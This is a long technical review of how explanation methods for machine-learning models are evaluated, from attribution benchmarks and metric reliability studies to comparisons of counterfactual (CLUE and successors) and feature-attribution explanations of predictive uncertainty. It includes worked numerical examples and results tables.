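The researchers extended the method to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables. For the silhouettes, they dropped classes that differed only in colour, which left 47 of the original 50. For the time series, they followed each bird's outline and recorded the distance of every point from the centre. The tabular data have three features, each with 101 possible values between 0 and 1, and the label is "yes" when

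0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The answer key for a table row is the fall in the trained network's output when one feature drops by one level (0.01). It describes the network, so it would be correct even if the network had learned the formula badly.

To compare an attribution e with the key g, the researchers use

similarity = sum over j of min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

with each list scaled to add up to 1. A perfect match scores 1. The averages were:

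| Method | Tables | Silhouettes | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 | – |
| LORE | 0.784 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 0.380 | – |
| SHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 | 0.007 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 | 0.442 |
| RISE | – | 0.343 | 0.522 |
| T-SHAP, better variant | – | – | 0.424 |

RISE masks random regions of the input, and T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that ordinary SHAP failed on the time series because it treated every time step as a separate feature, and a series can have up to 1,251 steps.

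The gradient scores nearly perfectly on tables largely because of the choice of key. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output almost exactly in proportion to the gradient, so the key is nearly the same as the gradient. For a model with the score 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 and the input (0.2, 1), lowering each feature by 0.01 gives shares of 0.82 and 0.18. SHAP values with a baseline of (0, 0) are 0.09 and 0.10, which gives shares of 0.47 and 0.53 and a similarity of only 0.66. These values correctly divide the score of 0.19, but the benchmark rates them lower because they measure the effect of moving each feature from zero to its current value, while the key measures the effect of a tiny decrease.

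Even when the correct attribution is known, a method's ranking depends on how the tester compares its attributions with the correct one. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity, but it scored highest, at 0.932, on a measure of how well an attribution separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the gradient scored 0.500. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, LIME did well because it first divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background, though it then often assigns importance to the wrong part of the bird.

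### Right about the model, wrong about the data

All these answer keys describe what the model uses. Haufe and colleagues argue that people usually want to know something about the data as well, and they give a small example in which the answer about the model differs from the answer about the data.

Suppose one coin toss sets the target Y to 0 or 1, a second, independent toss sets x2 in the same way, and x1 equals Y − x2. The model x1 + x2 then predicts Y perfectly, although x2 alone carries no information about Y. Adding x2 only cancels the noise it contributed to x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

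In a case with Y = 1 and x2 = 1, x1 is 0. The averages are 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. With these averages as replacements, SHAP gives x1 an importance of 0 and x2 an importance of 0.5. This is right about the model, because setting x2 to 0 and leaving x1 alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a researcher who took it as a sign that x2 is related to Y would be wrong. An explanation that named only x1 would identify the one feature associated with Y but leave out a feature that the model weights equally.

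The counterfactual (0, 0) has the same problem. It is valid, meaning that it flips the decision, and it changes one feature and occurs in the data. But changing x2 in the real world also changes x1 to 1, so acting on the counterfactual leaves the output at 1.

Haufe and colleagues describe a medical version where a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure differs with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading, and age then looks important. A suppressor like age can have a larger absolute weight than the informative feature. In another of their examples, x1 is the label (−1 or 1) plus noise, and x2 is only noise, correlated with the noise in x1. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the best linear model, by their formula, has weights of 0.70 for x1 and −0.71 for x2.

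Faithfulness tests don't detect this, because removing x2 does make the model worse. Haufe and colleagues therefore think these tests have the same limitation as the methods they assess.

### Can one key mark both kinds of explanation?

Haufe and colleagues derive a test from these examples that applies to both attributions and counterfactuals. A method has the *statistical association property* if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. They list gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that fail.

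This puts both kinds of explanation on one scale, but the scale has only two values, and every method on the list gets the lower one. A tester could refine it by measuring what share of the importance, or of the changed features, falls on suppressors. In the coin-toss case, SHAP would score 100%. The counterfactual could score either 100% or 0%, depending on how the search breaks ties, because lowering x1 to −1 and lowering x2 to 0 are equally large changes and both flip the decision.

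The bird and table benchmarks score only attributions. LORE, which explains decisions with rules and counterfactuals, was included only after the researchers had converted its output into importance scores. Correct counterfactuals can also be known if the model has few enough possible inputs, as in Mayne and colleagues' tests of language models. But a counterfactual is an input rather than a list of importance scores, so comparing the results with those for attributions would again require a conversion rule.

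### The first reliability tests

Real data usually come without known correct explanations, so researchers cannot directly check whether a measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. They can still check whether it is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed reliability checks from psychological testing, where reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

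They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. They also included an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the classifier at all. One measure was a deletion test, which they also ran in reverse, starting with the least important pixels, so that a small fall in the score is good. The other was a version of the faithfulness correlation that changes one pixel at a time. The checks were:

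- **Agreement between images.** Does the measure rank the attribution methods in the same order for every image? Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if it always does and 0 if the orders are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.
- **Inter-method reliability.** Do the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image?
- **Internal consistency.** Do different measures of faithfulness agree about the same attributions?

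The highest alpha was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which most measures ranked consistently low. Alpha was never above 0.18 for the pixel-by-pixel correlation. Inter-method reliability ranged from 0.13 to 0.67.

Internal consistency was poor too. The pixel-by-pixel correlation agreed only weakly with deletion from the top, with values from 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the attribution method. Deleting from the bottom instead of the top roughly reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed the ranking.

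For SHAP, the falls in score under the two deletion orders correlated at +0.77 across images. Consistent measures would give a negative correlation, because a good attribution should produce a large fall in one order and a small fall in the other. A likely explanation is that some images lose their score quickly whichever pixels are deleted first. The measure would then partly reflect the image rather than the attribution, which could also explain a high inter-method reliability.

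The averages are still meaningful despite the low agreement between images, because Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 images and could estimate each method's average precisely. But the averages can't be used to decide which method to trust for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues also stress that one model and one dataset can only show that such measures are sometimes unreliable. A larger study, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), found low alphas for most measures on several image datasets. Scores varied strongly between datasets, and no measure was generally superior.

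### MetaQuantus

Quantus is a software library with more than 30 measures of explanation quality. Some of its developers later built MetaQuantus, which tests the measures themselves. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) reason that a measure can't be validated against explanations that nobody can verify. They instead check each measure against two requirements. Its results should hardly change under noise too small to change the prediction, and they should change strongly under a disruption that does change it.

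The framework disturbs either the input or the network's weights and computes four numbers between 0 and 1:

- the average p-value from a test of whether small noise shifted the measure's scores
- the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after small noise
- 1 minus the average p-value after a disruption
- the share of scores that get worse after a disruption

Their average is the final result. Of ten measures tested on ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a deletion test, was the best at 0.698, and the faithfulness correlation was the worst at 0.480. The two stability measures, the local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity, scored 0.615 and 0.610.

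Hedström and colleagues note that no measure reached 1, but even an excellent measure would get only about 0.88 unless noise left its scores completely unchanged, because p-values average 0.5 when noise has no systematic effect. A measure that returned random numbers would get about 0.46, because its p-values would average 0.5, each of the three explanation methods in the ImageNet test would keep its rank a third of the time, and half of the scores would get worse. The faithfulness correlation, at 0.480 ± 0.080, therefore did hardly better than chance.

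The disruption tests rest on a weaker argument. A network with scrambled weights still behaves in some way, and an attribution could describe that behaviour accurately, so a faithfulness score that stays high after scrambling might be correct. A well-known check on explanations has a similar problem. It randomises a network's weights and tests whether the attribution changes. An edge detector would rightly fail, but Hedström and colleagues cite several groups that found confounding factors in the check.

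### LATEC and later comparisons

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It applies 20 measures to 17 attribution methods on photographs, medical volumes and 3D point clouds, in 7,560 combinations.

Klein and colleagues tested whether each attribution method's ranks varied significantly less across measures than random ranks would. On images, the ranks passed this test in a large majority of cases for SHAP and two related methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including DeepLIFT. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time, because the test used a 10% significance level.

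Some methods' ranks depend heavily on the choice of measure, so a researcher who reported only one measure could make such a method look very good or very bad. On images, one method based on a transformer's attention ranked first of 17 on three faithfulness measures and 16th or 17th on three others. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect on the model's output, ranked second by the faithfulness correlation and 16th by pixel-flipping.

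Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures, ranking the methods on each, and reporting the spread of the ranks along with their average. In their rankings, expected gradients, a method related to SHAP, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability, but on images it came last on all three complexity measures. They also found that rankings usually carried over between datasets of the same type. SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness in their study, whereas the retraining test used by Hooker and colleagues had favoured variants of this kind.

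Reporting the spread is a clear improvement, but the average rank depends on which measures are included. Six of the 11 faithfulness measures remove or restore pixels in order of importance, so the average mostly reflects results on deletion tests.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude from several such studies that many widely used measures are unreliable. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) also reports low agreement between methods, in this case for attributions of uncertainty. Shanklin and colleagues point out that even a perfectly reliable measure could capture the wrong requirement.

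### Many criteria at once

Researchers disagree about what that requirement should be. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, argue against looking for a single one. They reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported it only with selected examples, and one in five tested it on users. From the literature they drew twelve properties, known as Co-12:

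| Concerns | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Correctness, completeness, consistency (same input, same explanation), continuity (similar inputs, similar explanations), contrastivity (why this output and not another), covariate complexity (how understandable the features are) |
| Presentation | Compactness, composition (format), confidence (information about certainty) |
| User | Context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (fit with what people already believe), controllability (whether the user can influence it) |

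Nauta and colleagues mainly argue that people confuse these properties. Someone who finds an attribution reasonable is judging its coherence, but may think they are judging its correctness. Scoring each property separately makes this mistake visible. The list also suits a comparison of counterfactual and feature-importance explanations, since it doesn't put counterfactuals in a separate category.

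Co-12's twelve properties don't settle which explanation to choose. An explanation often has to become less compact to become more complete, and Co-12 doesn't say how to weigh the two. Some properties are also no use on their own. For example, a method that returns the same attribution for every input is perfectly stable, whether or not that attribution is correct. This suggests requiring an explanation to be correct before considering its other scores.

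### Correctness first

Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that most explanation methods have no definition of a correct answer. LIME, for example, came with no definition of which features it should highlight, so importance came to mean whatever LIME computes. They propose first stating what a user needs to know as a formal problem, then designing a method, analysing it mathematically and testing it on data with a known answer. They would assess stability and similar qualities last.

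One example is a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. A regulator would judge these cases very differently, but an ordinary attribution doesn't distinguish them.

The best reply is that the association property is right only for some purposes. Haufe and colleagues favour methods such as Pattern, which relates a linear model to each feature separately and so gives the suppressor x2 no importance. But if a clerk typed 0 instead of 1 for x2, the decision would flip, and a person checking only the features to which Pattern gives importance would miss the error. Haufe and colleagues accept that correctness can have several meanings. They also acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition matches what people wanted, and that finding changes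 that work in the real world generally requires a causal model, which is rarely known.

### Criteria that follow the use

Shanklin and colleagues also want the explanation's use to justify the criterion, but they don't expect it to determine a single formula, since it left some choices open in their credit case. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) supports the emphasis on use, citing studies in which non-technical users found little to act on in explanation systems that had done well in algorithmic tests.

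Developers who choose the criterion themselves could pick a flattering one, and LATEC's ranks show how much room there is to do so. Shanklin and colleagues propose making every choice explicit so that others can challenge it. This helps only if developers have to commit to the criterion before seeing the scores.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a member of a particular group understand something. By this standard, a SHAP chart that no one has tested on its readers isn't yet an explanation. The definition leaves open what the information has to be correct about.

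### Moving beyond post-hoc explanation

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Haufe (2026), doubt that better criteria can fix after-the-fact explanations of complex models. They argue that an explanation that captured everything the model does would be as hard to understand as the model, while a simpler one has to omit or distort something. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model with explanations. That drop includes the effect of the model's bad predictions, so it doesn't prove that the explanations did harm, but the explanations failed to alert the clinicians to the bias.

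Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts verify a model's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify it for use. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors prescribe safely although no one fully understands how it works. They want research on how models work to continue, and they accept that current explanation tools help developers find faults.

Checking a model's outputs can miss that it is right for bad reasons, as with the newsgroup classifier whose flaw LIME exposed. Afroogh and colleagues could count finding such flaws as debugging, so the real dispute is over explanations for the people a decision affects. For those explanations, the dilemma is weaker against counterfactuals than against attributions, because a valid counterfactual is simple and exactly true, though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. It can also tell a refused applicant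 what to change, which a certificate of good average performance would not.

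## Counterfactual and importance explanations of uncertainty compared

Attributions and counterfactuals can both explain a model's uncertainty instead of its score. Either might show a data scientist which groups of borrowers are too rare in the training data, or show a doctor which of a patient's readings are unusual compared with the model's training data.

Uncertainty differs from a typical score because a change that reduces it can easily go too far and raise it again. Suppose an ensemble has two members, with outputs 3·x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2, and its uncertainty is the variance of those outputs. For the input (1, 1), the outputs are 4 and 3, so the variance is 0.25. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values of the variance are 0.5 for x1 and −0.25 for x2, so x1 adds to the uncertainty and x2 reduces it. The members agree whenever x2 is twice x1, so lowering x1 to 0.5 gives a counterfactual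 with no uncertainty. A removal test might instead set x1 to 0, which gives outputs of 1 and 2 and leaves the variance at 0.25. The test would then mark both explanations wrong, even though both correctly identify x1.

### How CLUE searches

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) proposed Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method designed for Bayesian neural networks. These networks keep many plausible sets of weights instead of one, so they behave much like an ensemble.

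The obvious way to find an uncertainty counterfactual is to move the input in whichever direction lowers the uncertainty fastest. With handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, this produced images that looked like noise but made the network confident, much like adversarial examples. CLUE avoids them by searching only among inputs that a generative model can produce. The generative model is a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder compresses an input into a short code z (20 numbers for a digit of 784 pixels), and a decoder turns a code back into an input. The set of possible codes is the latent space. CLUE looks for the code that minimises

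L(z) = H(x) + λx · (sum over i of |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|) + λy · dy(f(x), f(x₀)), where x = decoder(z)

Here x₀ is the original input and H is the uncertainty, measured by entropy for classification and standard deviation for regression. The second term keeps the new input close to the original, and the third keeps the prediction similar. Antorán and colleagues set λy to 0 in their main experiments, so the predicted class was free to change. The algorithm works as follows:

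1. Encode the original input to get a starting code.
2. Decode the current code into an input.
3. Run the network on that input and compute L.
4. Adjust the code in the direction that lowers L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until L stops falling, for at most 35 rounds, and decode the final code.

For tables, the user sees every changed category and every numerical feature that moved by at least 15 percentile points. For images, the user sees a map of the pixels that CLUE made lighter or darker.

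CLUE's explanation depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. Antorán and colleagues found that a small autoencoder smooths away whatever is unusual about a digit, so encoding and decoding it removes much of the uncertainty before the search begins. The final map then shows what the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, which isn't necessarily what made the network uncertain. Larger autoencoders reduced the problem. The decoder also rebuilds every feature, which may explain the many redundant changes CLUE made in the CARLA benchmark.

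### An artificial source of data

A network can be confident about a strange input without good reason, so its own uncertainty is a poor measure of a counterfactual's quality. Antorán and colleagues therefore built a test in which they knew the true uncertainty. They trained a second generative model on a real dataset, then used it to generate the inputs and labels for training both the network and CLUE's autoencoder. They generated more inputs from the same model, explained the ones that made the network uncertain, and used the model to compute the label's true uncertainty for each original input and its counterfactual.

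For aleatoric uncertainty, the score is the fall in the source model's entropy or variance. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the network, so the source model can't be used to measure it. The researchers instead measured how much the network's error fell, using the source model's most likely label as the correct answer.

That substitute doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the true probability of the more likely class at one point is 0.55, and a perfectly trained network predicts 0.55. Its cross-entropy error is −ln(0.55), or about 0.60. At a second point, the true and predicted probabilities are both 0.95, and the error is about 0.05. Moving from the first point to the second would count as a large reduction in epistemic uncertainty, although the network had none at either point.

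#### Two rivals, converted into counterfactuals

The only earlier method that Antorán and colleagues knew of was uncertainty sensitivity analysis, a feature-importance method. It takes the gradient of the uncertainty with respect to each feature and averages its absolute size over a test set. To compare it with CLUE, they turned it into a counterfactual by taking a single step against the gradient:

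x′ = x₀ − η · (gradient of H at x₀)

where η is the size of the step.

The other competing method, U-FIDO, adapts a technique for explaining image classifiers. It learns a probability of replacing each feature. Each replaced feature gets its expected value under a generative model, given the remaining features. U-FIDO searches for a mask, or set of features to replace, that lowers the uncertainty, with a penalty to control the mask's size. It falls between the two kinds of explanation because its probabilities serve as importance scores and its replacement rule turns them into a new input.

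So the test puts an attribution and a counterfactual on one scale, but the attribution's score also depends on the rule of taking one straight step. In the two-member ensemble, the gradient of the variance at (1, 1) is (1, −0.5). Moving against the gradient with the right step size, 0.4, leads to (0.6, 1.2), where the members agree. With a curved uncertainty function in 784 dimensions, one step is much less likely to end at a sensible point.

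#### The results

Each method has a setting that trades the uncertainty removed against the distance moved. Antorán and colleagues tried many values and kept the best compromise, which they scored as

score = √((a² + b²) / 2)

Here a is the distance moved, as a share of the largest distance that CLUE or U-FIDO moved, and b is the shortfall in uncertainty removed, compared with the most that either removed. The ideal score is 0. A method that returns the original input has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0.71.

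They then repeated the test with a different penalty. Instead of the distance moved, a measured how much less likely the counterfactual was than the original input under the source model. The five datasets cover law students' grades (LSAT), reoffending (COMPAS), wine quality, credit card default and digits. Lower scores are better, and the best in each comparison is in bold:

| Dataset and uncertainty | Distance: sensitivity | Distance: CLUE | Distance: U-FIDO | Likelihood: sensitivity | Likelihood: CLUE | Likelihood: U-FIDO |
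|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | **0.36** | 0.697 | 0.419 | **0** |
| LSAT, aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | **0.51** | 0.672 | 0.070 | **0** |
| COMPAS, epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| COMPAS, aleatoric | **0.13** | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.122 | **0.044** | 0.303 |
| Wine, epistemic | 0.69 | **0.01** | 0.22 | 0.691 | **0** | 0.224 |
| Wine, aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | **0.02** | 0.001 | 0.128 | **0** |
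| Credit, epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.45** | 0.623 | **0** | 0.233 |
| Credit, aleatoric | 0.50 | **0.29** | 0.63 | 0.454 | **0.009** | 0.628 |
| MNIST, epistemic | 0.66 | **0.26** | 0.38 | 0.682 | **0.273** | 0.450 |
| MNIST, aleatoric | 0.68 | **0.27** | 0.50 | 0.698 | **0.146** | 0.516 |

CLUE has the best distance score outright in four of the ten settings, U-FIDO in four and sensitivity in one. In the remaining setting, epistemic uncertainty on COMPAS, all three tie at 0.71, no better than leaving the input unchanged. Sensitivity did little better than that in six other settings. CLUE's advantage is clearest on MNIST, which has by far the most features, while U-FIDO did better on LSAT, which has only four.

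According to the paper's text, CLUE ranks first on likelihood in 8 of 10 tasks. In the printed values, however, it is best outright in only six and shares the three-way tie in a seventh. U-FIDO is best in the other three.

The likelihood version is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because it penalises a counterfactual only for being less likely than the original, not for being far from it. A method could score close to 0 by giving everyone the same typical, unambiguous case. That wouldn't help explain any one person's result, so the distance columns seem the better guide.

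Building the artificial source from an autoencoder could favour CLUE, which searches in one, but any such advantage should help U-FIDO at least as much. Antorán and colleagues point out that U-FIDO also uses a generative model, and this model is of the same type as the source. They also repeated the comparison on real data, using the fall in the network's own uncertainty and the distance to the nearest training point. CLUE had the best ratio of the two on four of the five datasets, and U-FIDO was narrowly better on wine. But this check again uses the network being explained to score the explanations, which is the problem the artificial source was meant to solve.

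### Predicting when the network will be unsure

Antorán and colleagues also ran a simulatability test in which people predicted the network's uncertainty instead of its output. Each question showed an input on which the network was uncertain, a second input on which it was certain, and a third for the participant to classify as certain or uncertain. The four groups differed only in the second input, which was a CLUE counterfactual, a sensitivity counterfactual, a real case that another person had picked as similar, or a random real case. Each group had ten graduate students in machine learning, who answered 18 questions on the LSAT and COMPAS data.

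| Source of the certain example | All questions | Network was certain | Network was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

Without CLUE, participants mostly answered "uncertain", which was right whenever the network was uncertain. Antorán and colleagues attribute this to how they built the questions, in which a person had already matched every test input with a similar uncertain one. The gain came from CLUE's examples helping people recognise when a test input resembled an uncertain one but the network was certain about it.

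The gap of 20 percentage points is large, and CLUE did about equally well on both datasets. The reported p-values, all below 0.00003, overstate the certainty because each person answered many questions and everyone saw the same ones. The researchers acknowledge that the participants' answers may not be independent.

A smaller study used digits. The researchers removed sevens with a crossbar and fours with a closed top from the training data so that the network would be uncertain about them. Five students who saw labelled examples predicted its uncertainty correctly 67% of the time, and five who also saw CLUE's counterfactuals did so 88% of the time. The second group had more information, so this result doesn't show that counterfactuals are better than another kind of explanation. Nobody in either study saw importance scores. Even the sensitivity group saw a changed input, so the poor result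 for sensitivity is little evidence of how people would use a chart of the features that cause uncertainty.

### More counterfactuals, and faster ones

A model can be uncertain about an input for several reasons. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the network became confident if CLUE changed the prior convictions and the current charge, or if it changed sex and age. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) introduces three successors to CLUE, two of which look for such alternative sets of changes.

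δ-CLUE runs the search many times from random starting points, and never lets the code move further than a distance δ from the original. A larger δ gives lower uncertainty and more variety, but the counterfactuals lie further away. Many of the runs also end in nearly the same place.

∇-CLUE deals with the repetition by searching for k counterfactuals at once and rewarding differences between them:

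L(z₁, …, zₖ) = −λD · D(z₁, …, zₖ) + average of L(zᵢ)

To measure diversity, D, Ley and colleagues mainly used the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j). The determinant is 0 for two identical counterfactuals, is 0.75 for two at a distance of 1, and approaches 1 as they move further apart. They compared this with five other measures: the average distance between pairs, how far the set moves each feature up and down, the network's highest confidence in each class, the number of classes reached, and how evenly the set covers them. Increasing the weight λD improved nearly all of these measures, with little increase in uncertainty. This is some evidence that the improvement didn't depend on one formula, though measures of spread are bound to be related.

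GLAM-CLUE replaces the search with a single learned shift. To explain uncertain fours, it learns a vector that moves their codes towards those of clear fours, and adds the same vector to every new case. After 17.6 seconds of training, it took about 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. Its counterfactuals were of similar quality, and 98% were still classified as fours, compared with 87% for CLUE, which doesn't aim for a particular class. The best versions of GLAM-CLUE learned from CLUE's counterfactuals, so they require running the slow search first.

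Ley and colleagues tested none of the three on people. They hope that CLUE's success with users carries over, but ten counterfactuals take a reader much more effort to understand than one. Their baselines, such as the nearest confident training example, were also all counterfactuals.

### The reasons for leaving out LIME and SHAP

Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with LIME and SHAP only visually, by showing their maps side by side for a few digits. Even there, LIME and SHAP explained the probabilities of the three most likely classes, while CLUE explained the uncertainty. They call a quantitative comparison an interesting direction for future work and give two main reasons why these methods are hard to adapt.

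LIME and SHAP need a class to explain, which is awkward when several are about equally likely. Explaining the entropy of the prediction instead avoids this problem, because entropy combines the probabilities of all the classes.

The other, stronger reason is that feature-importance methods can only score features that are present, whereas CLUE can propose adding something, such as the missing stroke of a digit. SHAP gives importance only where the input differs from its reference, which for MNIST was a black image. The pixels of a missing stroke are black in both, so they receive no importance. But this limitation comes from the replacement rule. If the reference is a clear version of the same digit, those pixels do differ from it and can receive importance. The difficulty is then finding the clear version, which is what CLUE does.

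### Attributing entropy, variance and disagreement

Later methods attribute uncertainty to features in several ways. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, kept the Shapley formula but changed the payoff. In their example of why the usual payoff isn't enough, an outcome has mean X and standard deviation Z. SHAP assigns all the importance for the prediction to X, even though Z determines how far anyone should trust it.

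Watson and colleagues define several payoffs based on entropy, which can give the same feature different scores. Suppose a model has one feature, which is equally often 0 and 1, and the model is certain of "yes" when it is 1 and certain of "no" when it is 0. One payoff is the entropy of the outcome given the known features. This is 1 bit when the feature is unknown and 0 when it is known, so the feature gets −1 for removing all the uncertainty. Another payoff is the average entropy of the model's predictions. This is 0 whether or not the feature is known, so the feature gets 0. Watson and colleagues used the second payoff in their experiments. Its scores add up to the difference between the entropy of the prediction being explained and the average entropy over the data, so they explain why the model is less certain here than usual.

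The method works with any model that supplies an uncertainty estimate, and users can choose total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. In one test, the researchers added noise to a random feature in each of four datasets, and the attributions identified those features. In another, five features determined the average outcome and five others determined its spread. Attributions of the variance were close to zero for the features that affected only the average. The researchers did not compare the method numerically with CLUE.

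Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, took a simpler route for models that predict a quantity. They give the network a second output, so that it predicts a variance σ² as well as a mean μ, and train it to minimise

sum over examples of [ ln(σ²) + (y − μ)² / σ² ]

The first term discourages large variances, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted variance. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance where its errors tend to be large. Any ordinary attribution method can then explain the variance output. The researchers called this approach variance feature attribution (VFA). They tried it with SHAP, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes importance backwards through the network layer by layer. VFA covers only aleatoric uncertainty.

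Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain the disagreement within an ensemble. They compute an ordinary attribution for each member's output and then take the covariance of these attributions across members. In the two-member ensemble at (1, 1), the members' attributions are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the covariance matrix is

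| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| x2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The four entries add up to 0.25, the variance of the outputs. The negative entries appear because the member that responds more strongly to x1 responds less strongly to x2, so the two disagreements partly cancel.

To get one number per feature, a user can keep only the diagonal, which gives 1 and 0.25, or add up each column, which gives the earlier Shapley values of 0.5 and −0.25. The diagonal can be misleading because it shows x2 as a source of uncertainty, although removing x2 would raise the variance from 0.25 to 1. Yet the diagonal did better when Bley and colleagues tested both methods on seven datasets. They measured the area under the deletion curve, using the variance instead of the score, so lower is better. With LRP as the underlying attribution, the diagonal averaged 0.269 and the column sums 0.284. Integrated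 gradients averaged 0.333 and a sampled version of Shapley values 0.303. Bley and colleagues suggest that the interactions between features hold only near the original input and become unreliable as more features change.

Sensitivity analysis came last of the nine methods, at 0.482, and last again with a different type of ensemble. It was also the only pure attribution in Antorán and colleagues' comparison, so the attribution that CLUE beat there was probably one of the weakest available.

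Papers on the newer methods don't all agree that attributions are easy to adapt to uncertainty. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) argues that existing gradient methods explain uncertainty badly, partly because uncertainties are small numbers whose gradients tend to vanish. It also requires every attribution to be positive, which is wrong as a general rule because x2 reduces the uncertainty in the two-member ensemble.

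### Studies that score both kinds together

Two later studies made the kind of comparison that Antorán and colleagues had left for future work. Both turned CLUE's counterfactual into importance scores by measuring how much it changed each feature.

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) compared CLUE with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, all adapted to explain entropy. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one. The paper also tested these methods with a counterfactual as the reference, meaning a similar image in the same predicted class about which the model has almost no uncertainty. The paper's own method adds a path through an autoencoder's latent space, so that the images along the way look realistic.

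One of their tests blurs the pixels that an explanation ranks as the largest sources of uncertainty, and records the largest share of the entropy that this removes. The figures below allow blurring of up to 5% of the image's information for digits and clothes, and up to 10% for three tasks on photographs of faces. Higher is better:

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Smiles | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
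|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| SHAP | 0.319 | 0.222 | – | – | – |
| SHAP, counterfactual reference | 0.683 | 0.302 | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual reference | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.179 |
| Path through latent space | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.278 | 0.233 |

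Adapting LIME worked as badly as Antorán and colleagues had feared, but plain integrated gradients beat CLUE on all five tasks, and SHAP beat CLUE on both tasks where the researchers ran it. The ranking is less clear in a second test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels that reduce the uncertainty most. On the faces in this test, CLUE scored 0.349 for smiles and 0.177 for eyebrows, close to plain integrated gradients' 0.354 and 0.155.

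The blurring test also discards most of what a counterfactual contains. If CLUE removes the uncertainty about a digit by adding a stroke, it marks pixels that are black in the original, and blurring black pixels hardly changes them. CLUE would then score poorly on the test, even if its counterfactual removed all of the network's uncertainty. So Perez and colleagues show that CLUE's change map is a poor attribution, but not that CLUE gives poor explanations. Their best results all used a counterfactual as the reference, and for these image tasks the two kinds of explanation seem to work better together than alone.

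Iversen and colleagues compared CLUE with VFA and with their own version of Watson and colleagues' method. They planted five features that controlled the noise in the outcome and checked what share of them each method ranked in its top five. On synthetic data with 75 features and the simpler type of noise, VFA with SHAP found 85% of the planted features on average, Watson and colleagues' method found 59%, and CLUE found 7%, about the same as a random ranking would. On real aircraft-control data with the planted features added, CLUE found 41%, compared with 11% expected by chance and 88% for VFA.

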